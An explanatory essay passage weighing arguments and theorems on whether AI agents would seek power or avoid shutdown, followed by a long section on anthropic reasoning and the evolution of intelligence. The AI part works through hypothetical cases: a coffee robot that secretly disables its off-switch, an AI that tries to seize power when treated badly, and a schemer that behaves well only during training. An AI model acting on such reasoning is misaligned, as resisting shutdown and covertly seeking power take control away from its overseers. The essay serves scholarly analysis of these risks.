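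Omohundro also denies that he is anthropomorphising. He says his reasoning applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees and bacteria. If he is right, single-minded machines should resemble single-minded companies, so the resemblance Chiang noticed doesn't show that anyone invented the machines by copying the companies. The resemblance isn't independent evidence for Omohundro's argument either, because people with human ambitions run the companies.

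The same kind of reasoning can also lead to gentler conclusions. Sharadin describes a common interpretation of Immanuel Kant, on which Kant argued that people sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help one another. This form of argument can't depend on agents being ambitious, since it favours cooperation when they are weak enough to need each other.

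We can test for projection by removing every word for an emotion and checking whether the inference still works. Omohundro's talk uses many such words, describing machines that "want" things and "feel" incentives. The table applies the test to the coffee robot.

| With emotion | Without emotion | What we still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The robot wants to live. | The robot is less likely to deliver the coffee if someone switches it off. | Whether this is true of the task |
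| The robot will fight to stay on. | The robot chooses the action most likely to deliver the coffee, and that action is to resist. | Whether resisting would help more than it would hinder |
| The robot doesn't care whom it hurts. | Harm to people doesn't lower the robot's ranking of an action. | How the robot ranks actions, and why |

The argument that staying on is useful does not assume that a robot fears death. Whether a robot resists being switched off depends on whether resisting makes it more likely to achieve its goal. Suppose a robot has a 99% chance of delivering coffee if it goes straight to the kitchen, because there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off. Disabling the switch would remove that risk but create a 3% chance that someone notices and stops the robot, so it would do better to leave the switch alone. If it could disable the switch instantly and secretly, it would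 do so, because its chance of success would rise to 100%.

The claim that the robot would kill anyone in its way assumes that it gives human life no weight. Such a robot could kill someone for coffee without cruelty or any other emotion. But a robot instructed to fetch coffee may still give weight to human life. That depends on how people built or trained it, and Russell's argument applies to a robot with "the sole directive" of fetching coffee.

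An argument can pass the test and still rest on assumptions drawn from familiar things. Omohundro recalls audience members shouting that economics doesn't describe intelligence. They raised a fair question, because a mind might not rank all its options on one scale. Assuming that an AI must pursue a single goal literally and without limit could be mechanomorphism, and removing emotional words from the argument wouldn't reveal it.

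Recent defenders of the argument have made more modest claims. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on whether humanity will survive AI, accept that AIs may not want power strongly enough to seek our extinction. They also accept that, given Gallow's results, some traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals. They suggest strengthening the argument by assuming more about AIs' circumstances. For example, people might constantly destroy AIs and replace them with better models, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals. Under those conditions, a desire for power or survival would be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

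Bad treatment could give an AI a reason to seize power even if it felt no resentment. Suppose an AI would achieve 80% of what it values by cooperating. If it tried to seize power, it would have a 30% chance of achieving everything it values and would otherwise achieve none of it. Cooperating is the better option. But if people treated the AI so badly that cooperating would achieve only 10%, trying to seize power would be better by its own values, as long as it gave no weight to the harm it would cause. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an AI with the same goals and abilities could behave differently depending on how people treat it.

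## What can be proved about agents with unknown goals

Bostrom's claim that some means would serve "a wide range" of goals is hard to test one goal at a time. Several researchers have instead treated an unknown goal as a random draw and worked out mathematically what an agent would do under most draws. They represent ignorance by favouring no outcome in advance, so an agent is as likely to value paperclips at 5 and stamps at 1 as the reverse. This applies the principle of indifference to goals, so the researchers still have to decide what counts as a single outcome.

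### A definition of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In the paper's model, the world has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In the model, the agent always takes the actions with the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

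Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- V*(s) is the most reward that the agent can expect if it starts from *s*.
- R(s) is the reward for *s* itself. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it already is.
- E is the average over all the goals that the agent might have.
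- (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. After shutdown, an agent gets the same reward forever, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. If an agent can settle permanently in whichever of two states it prefers, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

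These figures depend on how we draw the goals. If we were sure the agent wanted to be off, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any set of rewards, arrange them among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each state. They prove that if one state offers a copy of everything another offers, perhaps with different labels, it has at least as much power in most arrangements. "Most" here means at least as many as favour the other state. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an action that keeps more options open is best in most arrangements.

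### Three rooms and shutdown

Suppose, as a simplified case, that an agent will end up permanently in one of three rooms or in shutdown, and cares only about where it ends up. The rewards for the four outcomes are 0, 1, 5 and 100, but we don't know which outcome has which reward. Shutdown gets the 100 in 6 of the 24 possible assignments, so a room is the best choice in the other 18.

We can get the same result without listing the cases. In any arrangement where shutdown is best, swapping its reward with a room's makes that room best. There are three rooms to swap with, so each arrangement that favours shutdown corresponds to three that favour a room. This works for any four different rewards.

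Turner and colleagues present their result partly as an answer to people who think worries about power-seeking AI come from anthropomorphism, and their proof does not assume that the agent has fear or ambition. But the result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If γ were 0, the agent would care only about its next reward. Shutdown and the doorway to the rooms would each be a single state one step away, so neither would have an advantage.

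The result isn't true by definition either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet north is the better move for only a third of goals. Gaining power can mean taking a detour, just as a traveller may be able to reach more towns from a distant station but do better to use the local one if it serves the town they want.

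Real agents rarely find the best possible actions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. The extension depends on the procedure being *retargetable*, meaning that a change in its goal can redirect its choice, as the swap did in the example. It no longer assumes perfect decisions, but it still relies on counting rearranged goals.

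The theorems also concern power only in the sense of keeping options open, which may not hurt anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that this conjecture needs a separate argument, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in the theorems' sense.

### Dreamland

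Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced shutdown with a place he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely among a large number of harmless states inside, such as counting its seventh sheep or counting its eighth.

Suppose that Dreamland has twelve states. The agent can now end up in any of 15 places, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best place is therefore in Dreamland in 12 cases out of 15, or 80%, and is a room in the other 3. The argument that agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most of them would choose to stay in Dreamland forever.

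Anyone who accepts this conclusion must also accept that there is an easy way to make AI safe and that the original threat is no longer very worrying. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the response that a sophisticated agent would see that the twelve states are much alike and value them similarly. Dreamland would then count as one outcome and be best in 1 case out of 4, just as shutdown was. But this response gives up the method of counting states. The three rooms may also be alike in every way an agent would care about. If so, they too count as one outcome, and shutdown is best half the time.

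A defender could reply that the real world contains far more than three rooms, so Dreamland would have to be enormous to match it. That may be true, but to compare their sizes we would again have to decide which differences count. The theorem holds for any list of states, but, like the principle of indifference, it doesn't determine which list to use.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow lets the agent care about everything that happens, including its own actions. An agent that loves calculating pi might dislike taking time off to seize the world's computers, even if it could calculate faster afterwards. He considers complete ways the world could turn out, which he calls worlds, and makes three assumptions about how much an unknown agent would value each of them:

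- We expect it to value every world equally, on average.
- It is as likely to value a world more than this average by a given amount as to value it less by the same amount.
- Learning how much it values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

He then proves that, in any single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options, even if one is conquering the world and the other is dancing the Macarena. He also proves that each option has at least a 25% chance of being chosen when there are three, and at least a 12.5% chance when there are four.

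When there are more than two options, some can still be more likely to be chosen than others. Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, if we also assume that the value of every world follows the same bell curve. Suppose one option is certain to lead to one outcome, and two others are gambles, each with a 50% chance of either of two other outcomes. A gamble's expected utility is the average of two values, and a high one and a low one often cancel out, so the certain outcome is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad. It is the best of the three options for about 36.6% of random desires, and each gamble is best for about 31.7%.

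Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, which supports part of Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them so that it will choose A. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. If each is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, there is a two-in-three chance that it does best by keeping its desires.

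The same reasoning gives a bias towards keeping later choices open. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it takes one. It should take the first prize only if it wants that one most, which has a probability of 1/5. Otherwise it should wait.

This bias favours options that lead to more choices, even when they risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so many agents with random goals would play. Killing off humanity might remove a threat to an agent's later choices, but it would also remove other agents who present it with decisions. Gallow adds that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do it. People asked for a number between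 one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

Critics object that the independence assumption is unrealistic. An agent that greatly values a world where it counts 600 grains of sand will probably put a similar value on a world where it counts 601. On Gallow's assumption, we could learn nothing about the second value from the first.

Dropping the assumption could weaken or strengthen the result. If the five prizes were nearly identical mugs, the agent would gain almost nothing by waiting, so the bias towards later choices would be weaker. But if the agent wanted as much as possible of something, such as counted grains of sand, the worlds it valued highly would have a lot in common, and better tools might help it reach all of them.

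Comparing particular plans can also give a different result from comparing first steps. Suppose an agent could bring about any of nine outcomes if it first improved its tools, and only a tenth outcome if it did not. For any one of the nine, the agent is as likely to prefer it to the tenth as the reverse. But if each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that improving its tools is the right first step. Gallow's bias towards later choices accounts for this. But he points out that the results of improving one's mind or technology are hard to predict, so the bias against leaving things to chance counts against improving them. His theorems don't determine which bias would be stronger in a real decision.

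He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. The biases are weak partly because of his assumptions, so his result is better evidence that nobody has proved the stronger claim than that the claim is false.

### When one position gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the independence assumption. He assumes only that shuffling an agent's values among outcomes doesn't change how probable those values are, that no set of values is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes. He proposes four ways to make "wider" precise, and proves results about how an agent with randomly drawn values would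 choose between a more powerful position and a less powerful one.

| What makes a position more powerful | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| It offers everything the other does, and more | It is more likely to take this position than the other |
| It extends what the other offers in every direction | It is almost certain to take this position |
| It offers everything the other does, and more, after we relabel the outcomes | It is at least as likely to take this position as the other |
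| It extends what the other offers in every direction, after we relabel the outcomes | It is more likely to take this position than the other |

"In every direction" means that an agent in the stronger position can do anything it could do in the weaker one, and can also adjust the result by moving a little probability from any outcome to any other. Money or computing power might come close to this. Survival fits the first row, if we idealise a little, because a dead agent can only do nothing, and a living one has that option too. Free information is similar because an agent can always ignore it.

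The guarantee in the third row is weaker because extra options may help only agents who would have chosen that position anyway. For example, a restaurant that adds a second fish dish pleases people who were already coming for fish, but doesn't attract anyone who prefers the steakhouse next door.

Gallow had warned that some definitions make power valuable in a trivial way. Power is useful to an agent that gives up nothing to have it, but so are birthday candles. Tarsney answers that his results also show that an agent that could extend its options in every direction would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to do so, whatever its goals. He admits that real decisions seldom fit the first two rows, because most actions rule out something that another action would have allowed.

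Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions if a random agent must always be more likely to choose the position with more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has to choose between two kinds of influence. It can eliminate one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3, or boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

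An easily pleased agent values three of the four outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it eliminates the bad outcome and 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 if it boosts a good one. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it eliminates a bad outcome and 1/2 if it boosts the good one.

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
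|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can predict an agent's choice without knowing which outcomes it likes if we know that it is easily pleased. A random agent would almost certainly choose to eliminate an outcome if almost all agents were easily pleased, and to boost one if almost all were hard to please. Neither assumption favours any outcome in advance. So neither kind of influence gives both kinds of agent more power than the other, and to predict the choice we need to know something about how agents get their goals.

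### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks we can predict more when an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power is worth 1 to both agents in the example, because each could choose an outcome it values at 1. No other position can be better for any agent. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the probabilities changes expected utility only slightly.

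How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its goals. Suppose a failed attempt leads to an outcome worth 0. The hard-to-please agent can get 1/2 by boosting its favourite outcome, so it would gamble if its chance of success was above 1/2. The easily pleased agent can already get 1 by eliminating the outcome it dislikes, so it would never gamble. Tarsney accepts that agents may not seek absolute power if their prospects are already very good or if they would lose a lot by seeking it. He thinks we may learn little from his results about a world with many powerful rivals, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

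An agent can have power in this sense without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People who want different toppings and won't give way can't all have that power, so an agent that seeks power among them will also, to some extent, be trying to take it from others.

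### Trained agents

Thorstad's most general objection is that we can't predict how a particular agent will behave by counting rearranged goals, because an agent acts on the values it has. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street (which he values at 1), rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). There are 24 ways to shuffle these numbers, and helping is best in only 6 of them, just as shutdown was. But he is not three times as likely to commit a crime as to help. He could not easily have had the shuffled values, and adding more crimes to the list would hardly make him more dangerous.

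*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) adds that the theorems assume very little about an AI's designers. They may show that designers should use some judgement when choosing what to reward. But people want to know what will happen when designers do use judgement, and that depends on how well training works.

The theorems are valid, but we can't assume that they apply to real AI systems. Tarsney agrees that he has given no reason to think the goals of those systems will be close to random. He says a default tendency to seek power could still matter, because developers might find it hard to be sure before releasing a system that training had removed it. In his view, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But the theorems don't support that figure if the system's goals are far from random.

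Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the calculation. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been the best possible. For the video-game program that learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, the set includes both going right and reaching the coin. They assume the agent learns a goal drawn at random from this set.

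The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it visited in training. Training never gave it a reward for any of the new states, so we can shuffle their rewards without changing how well the goal fits the training. The proof swaps rewards as before, this time between shutdown and a state the agent can keep returning to. Krakovna and Kramar count shutdown's reward only once, so an agent that cares enough about the future would rather keep returning to a state with a high reward than shut down for the same reward. If there are *n* such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals, which is 75% for three states and 99% for 99.

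This is a partial reply to Thorstad, because the goals now have to fit what the agent did in training. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax or test, including the assumption that no reward is negative. If rewards could be negative, an agent might prefer shutdown because that would end its losses.

The most important assumption is that the learned goal is random, which means that nothing the agent learned in training constrains its values in a new situation. But the coin program's wrong goal was closely related to its training, which suggests that what a system learns can carry over to new situations. A system that had learned to let people switch it off might continue to do so.

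*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could strengthen the wrong goals. A schemer, which behaves well only until training ends, would earn high rewards, and these would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. The argument applies even if goals aren't random, but only if the AI already has a far-reaching goal of the wrong kind and can tell when training has ended.

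## What life on Earth can tell us about minds elsewhere

The theorems about random goals leave out where a mind came from. Extraterrestrial minds, if there are any, presumably came from natural selection or from something that natural selection produced, and we can study natural selection on Earth. But Earth is only one planet, and it isn't a random sample, because we could only have been born on a planet with life.

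This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because evidence can be observed only under certain conditions. A telephone survey that asks people whether they have a phone will find that all of them do, even in a country where phones are rare.

### What our existence tells us

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. To compare the hypothesis that intelligence is common with the hypothesis that it is rare, we multiply the odds we started with by

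P(evidence | common) / P(evidence | rare),

where each term is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true.

Suppose there are a million suitable planets, and intelligence is either common, arising on one in ten of them, or rare, arising on one in 100,000. In both cases, every observer will find that intelligence arose on their own planet. So if we take it as given that there are observers somewhere, finding intelligence on our own planet is equally probable in both cases and doesn't change the odds that intelligence is common. As Brewer (2008) puts it in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, if only one planet had intelligent life, we would find ourselves on it.

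We can learn a little about minds elsewhere from life on Earth if we don't take the existence of observers as given. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) calculate that our existence counts only against hypotheses on which observers would probably never have arisen anywhere. If *p* is the chance that observers arise on any one planet and there are *N* planets, the chance that they arise at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

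| Chance on each planet | Chance of observers somewhere among a million planets |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Practically 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.63 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

Our existence is strong evidence against the last row but doesn't help us choose between the first two rows. There may be far more than a million habitable planets, in which case even rarer intelligence would be consistent with our existence.

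Some theorists reject this use of the evidence. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, a hypothesis gains support if it makes your existence more likely, and more observers mean more chances for one of them to be you. The statistician Radford Neal reached a similar conclusion by treating everything you remember as evidence. In our example, there are 10,000 times as many inhabited planets if intelligence is common as there are if it is rare, so someone with exactly your memories is about 10,000 times as likely to exist.

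Critics find it presumptuous to settle a question about the universe this way. Brewer and colleagues imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and does not know even the order of magnitude of the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. By Neal's method, she could be 99.9% sure that this chance is more than one in a thousand. If there are *M* observers, the chance that one of them is exactly like Alice is proportional to *M*. Brewer and colleagues avoid Alice's conclusion by multiplying this by the chance that an observer picked at random would be her, which is 1/*M*, so the two factors cancel.

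Neal's defenders could answer that nobody picked Alice at random, and that a surprising conclusion isn't necessarily a mistake. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but anyone who claims that our existence shows that intelligence is common has to side with Neal.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) objects for a different reason. It argues that we should judge the probability of abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, as it stood before life began. Earth was then a typical lifeless planet, so the fact that life began here would suggest that it usually begins on such planets. But we are asking about Earth only because life began here. Someone who chose a lottery ticket because it had won could also say that it was typical before the draw, and would badly overestimate the chance of winning.

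### Why an early start might matter

We had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but life didn't have to begin there as early as it did on Earth. When life began can therefore give us information that its existence alone doesn't.

In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) estimate how much we can learn from life's early start here about how readily it begins elsewhere. They assume that life has a constant chance per year of beginning once a planet is habitable. In their "optimistic" case, Earth became habitable 0.5 billion years after it formed, and life existed by 0.7 billion years. They also assume that intelligence takes at least another billion years to evolve, so life had to begin by 3.5 billion years for anyone to be here now, at 4.5 billion.

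Life then had 3.0 billion years to begin, and it began within the first 0.2 billion. If life begins easily, we should expect such an early start. If life is extremely unlikely to begin but did so once anyway, it was equally likely to begin at any point in the 3.0 billion years, so the chance of such an early start is 0.2/3.0, or 1 in 15. The early start therefore favours the view that life begins easily by 15 to 1, a ratio statisticians call a *Bayes factor*.

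But if intelligence takes at least 3.1 billion years to evolve, life had to begin within 1.4 billion years of Earth's formation. A cautious date for the earliest evidence of life is 1.3 billion years after Earth formed, which means life took up to 0.8 of the 0.9 billion years available to begin, and the Bayes factor falls to about 1.1. An early start then tells us almost nothing, because if life had started late, nobody would be around to notice.

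A Bayes factor changes the starting odds but doesn't supply them. Spiegel and Turner tried spreading their initial probability evenly over possible rates of abiogenesis, and then over possible waiting times. The first assumption made life common and the second made it rare, almost regardless of the evidence. This is the same problem as with Bertrand's chords. Spiegel and Turner preferred to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, which still left a 12% chance that life begins less than once per billion years on a planet like the early Earth. Allowing for even lower rates would have raised that figure.

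*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) estimates together how quickly life begins and how quickly intelligence evolves. Fossil microbes in Australian rocks almost 3.5 billion years old favour a rapid origin of life over a slow one by at least 2.8 to 1. If disputed traces of carbon in crystals 4.1 billion years old came from living things, the ratio would rise to at least 8.7 to 1. Both figures are minimums because they assume that intelligence evolves slowly, and any faster rate would raise them. Kipping finds odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely re-emerge if Earth's history ran again.

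Five years later, in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), Kipping used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. The result favored a rapid start to life by about 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence.

Someone who thought rapid and slow origins of life equally likely should now be 93% confident in a rapid one, but someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against a rapid origin should be only about 1.3% confident. As Kipping says, these figures apply only to planets like the early Earth, which may be rare.

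A second origin of life would be much better evidence. Spiegel and Turner point out that we were bound to find life on our own planet, but not to find it elsewhere or to discover that it began twice on Earth. Life that began independently on Mars, for example, would not be subject to the same selection effect.

### Carter's hard steps

Even if life begins easily, it may seldom lead to intelligence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued for this from a coincidence in timing. Humans appeared about 5 billion years after Earth formed, roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. It is surprising that the time humans took to appear is so close to the Sun's lifetime, because the speed of evolution has no obvious connection with how fast a star burns its fuel.

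Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. If it takes much less time than a star lasts, we should have appeared much earlier. If it takes about as long as a star lasts, the match between the two times would be a coincidence. If it takes far longer, it would never evolve on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would often appear a good way through the star's life. Carter thought this last possibility the most plausible, which would make creatures like us very rare.

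He suggested that evolution had to get through one or more *hard steps*, each of which would usually take longer than the planet remains habitable. The time left after the last step is a clue to how many there were.

If there is one hard step and it does happen, it is about equally likely to happen at any time in the habitable period *T*, so on average it comes halfway through. If there are *n* hard steps, the successful planets are those on which all *n* happen in the right order before time runs out. Their dates are then spread like *n* random points on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, and the last gap is the time left. Its expected length is therefore

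*T* / (*n* + 1).

On planets where both steps succeeded, a step that would usually take 100 billion years and one that would usually take a trillion look the same in the dates. We therefore can't use the dates to work out how difficult each step was or how rare such planets are.

| Number of hard steps | Expected time left if *T* is 10 billion years | Expected time left if *T* is 5.6 billion years |
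|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 2 | 3.3 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 5 | 1.7 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 9 | 1.0 billion | 0.6 billion |

Carter used the Sun's whole lifetime, which leaves 5 billion years and suggests one step, or perhaps two. But the Sun is slowly getting brighter, which will probably make Earth uninhabitable long before the Sun dies. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, put the habitable period at about 5.6 billion years, of which 4.6 billion have passed. One billion years left out of 5.6 suggests four or five steps.

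This estimate is very rough. Mills and colleagues give the remaining time as 1.0 billion years, plus or minus 0.5, which would allow about three to nine steps. Chance also matters, because the formula gives only an average. With just two hard steps, the second would still have about a one-in-three chance of falling in the last billion years.

Supporters of the model can point to five events that fit it fairly well: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once. The intervals between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.93 billion the formula predicts for five steps.

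### Lost evidence and closed windows

Mills and colleagues doubt that any of these events was improbable. An event may look unique because the evidence of its other occurrences has disappeared. Plants and algae get their energy from structures descended from a bacterium that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they discovered that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures from another bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

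An evolutionary step may also happen only once because the first success prevents a second. Once one kind of oxygen-releasing organism had filled the oceans, any others just beginning to develop that ability would have had to compete with it. Life itself may have destroyed the conditions in which it began, since oxygen would have damaged the chemistry that led to the first organisms.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared late in Earth's history because the environment was not suitable for us earlier. People can live permanently only where there is at least about 53–59% as much oxygen as in today's atmosphere, and the air didn't reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. Earth has been suitable for humans for only about the last 9% of its history. An open fire needs even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level, so a species that lived before the air contained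 that much could hardly have smelted metal.

Defenders of hard steps can reply that this moves the coincidence to the timing of oxygen's rise. If oxygen usually takes far longer to build up than a planet remains habitable, its rise is a hard step, and we would again expect the few planets that succeed to do so late. Mills and colleagues accept that a version of the model would survive if the rise of oxygen was improbable. They argue that oxygen's rise was probably only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, but they don't know whether Earth was fast or slow compared with other planets.

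They claim to offer a testable alternative but have not refuted Carter. If they are right, telescopes should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, such atmospheres should be rare even where there is life. These observations would be better evidence than the date humans appeared on Earth, because our existence doesn't depend on what happened on the planets we observe.

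### Has intelligence evolved more than once?

Biologists have argued about this question without Carter's mathematics. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the early animals of about 500 million years ago and letting it run again. He thought luck had largely decided which of those animals left descendants, so a second run would almost certainly not produce anything like human intelligence.

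Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, reached the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected examples of *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Octopuses and vertebrates, for instance, both have camera-like eyes. He argued that there are few good solutions to the problems organisms face, and that lineages will keep evolving them, including something like human intelligence. He also thought that life might seldom begin, so his view doesn't imply that intelligence like ours is common in the galaxy.

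In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell asks which cases of repeated evolution are evidence against Gould's view. Image-forming eyes may have evolved 40 times, but animals as different as flies and mice build them using related genes inherited from a common ancestor. The repetition therefore shows that animals with these genes tend to evolve eyes, but not that another run of history would produce the genes, which is what Gould doubted. So Powell looks for repetitions that don't depend on a shared way of building the feature. He considers the complex minds of vertebrates, arthropods, and cephalopods such as octopuses to be promising cases.

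Apes, crows and octopuses differ in how much independent evidence they give about minds elsewhere. Chimpanzees add little to what we learn from humans, because most of their intelligence probably comes from the ancestor they share with us. Treating the two species as separate origins of intelligence would mostly count the same origin twice.

Crows use tools and solve problems, and the last common ancestor of crows and humans lived more than 300 million years ago. Much of crows' ability probably evolved separately from ours, but that ancestor already had a backbone, eyes and a brain with the same main divisions as ours. Crows are therefore evidence that vertebrate brains can become clever in more than one way, but they don't show how often anything like a vertebrate brain evolves.

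Octopuses are the most informative of the three. They also use tools, but the ancestor they share with mammals was presumably a tiny, quite unintelligent marine worm, as Mills and colleagues note. Inferences from octopus intelligence are also largely free of the selection effect that biases inferences from our own, because our existence required our ancestors to become intelligent but didn't require octopuses to.

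Even octopuses and people share many features, including nerve cells, a need for oxygen and the same genetic code. They evolved intelligence separately, but only after these features were in place. Octopuses are therefore some evidence that animals with nerve cells tend to become intelligent, but we can't infer from them how often life elsewhere would evolve nerve cells or anything that could do the same job.

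None of these animals has developed the technology that SETI looks for. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have prevented other species from developing it by driving close relatives such as the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers debate whether humans caused those extinctions. Neanderthals were so closely related to us that, even if they had developed such technology, it would hardly count as a second origin.

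### Good tricks

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *good tricks* for features that evolve again and again. Eyesight is one, because it is useful in many environments. An essay published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, compares good tricks with Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals. Both are useful in many situations, so we can expect to see them without knowing much about the individual case.

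Bostrom's idea is broader, as the essay points out. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, and only the environment varies. Bostrom considers agents whose environments and final goals both vary. A good trick for reproducing might be useless to an agent that wanted to calculate pi.

The two also come about differently. An agent adopts an instrumental goal because it recognises that something would help. Natural selection requires no such recognition, so a squirrel can bury nuts without knowing that winter is coming. A planner can also accept being worse off for years to build something that will help later, whereas evolution can reach a good trick only through intermediate forms that survive and reproduce.

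As a result, an evolved creature may come to value survival for its own sake, as people usually do, and not only as a means. An evolved alien might therefore protect itself even when doing so no longer helped it achieve anything else.

There is also better evidence for good tricks than for the goals of superintelligent machines. Biologists can count how often eyes evolved and look for cases where they disappeared, as in some fish that live in dark caves. No one can yet make similar observations of superintelligent machines. Examples of good tricks on Earth can't replace those observations, because they all evolved under selection for reproduction.

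### What natural selection predicts about aliens

Some biologists try to avoid generalising from Earth by starting from the theory of natural selection. In *Darwin's aliens* (2017), Samuel Levin and colleagues at Oxford argue that, without a designer, only natural selection can produce organisms that seem designed for a purpose. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, none of which depends on carbon, DNA or a planet like ours. Aliens that evolved, whatever they are made of, should therefore have features that helped their ancestors to reproduce.

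Levin and colleagues also predict that complex aliens will be made of parts within parts, with some mechanism that keeps conflict between them under control. On Earth, complexity has increased through *major transitions*, in which organisms that used to reproduce separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger one. Animals evolved from single cells in this way. The parts have to cooperate, which is easier if something aligns their interests. The cells in your body are nearly identical genetically because they all come from one fertilised egg, so a skin cell loses nothing in evolutionary terms by helping an egg or sperm cell to reproduce.

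This prediction rules out a complex evolved alien whose parts had always competed freely. It describes how an alien is put together, but gives little idea of what it would think or want. Mills and colleagues add that the change from primate groups to human societies was on the original list of major transitions but doesn't meet the stricter definition biologists now use, because people can still reproduce as individuals. So even if complex aliens must have gone through major transitions, it doesn't follow that any of them became intelligent.

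Arik Kershenbaum, a zoologist at Cambridge, makes bolder predictions in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020). He asks what problems any evolving animal would face and what behaviour would solve them. Animals that must find food will often need to move, and animals that live in groups will need to communicate. He expects intelligent aliens to be social and to have something like language, because they would need to exchange complicated messages to cooperate in complex ways.

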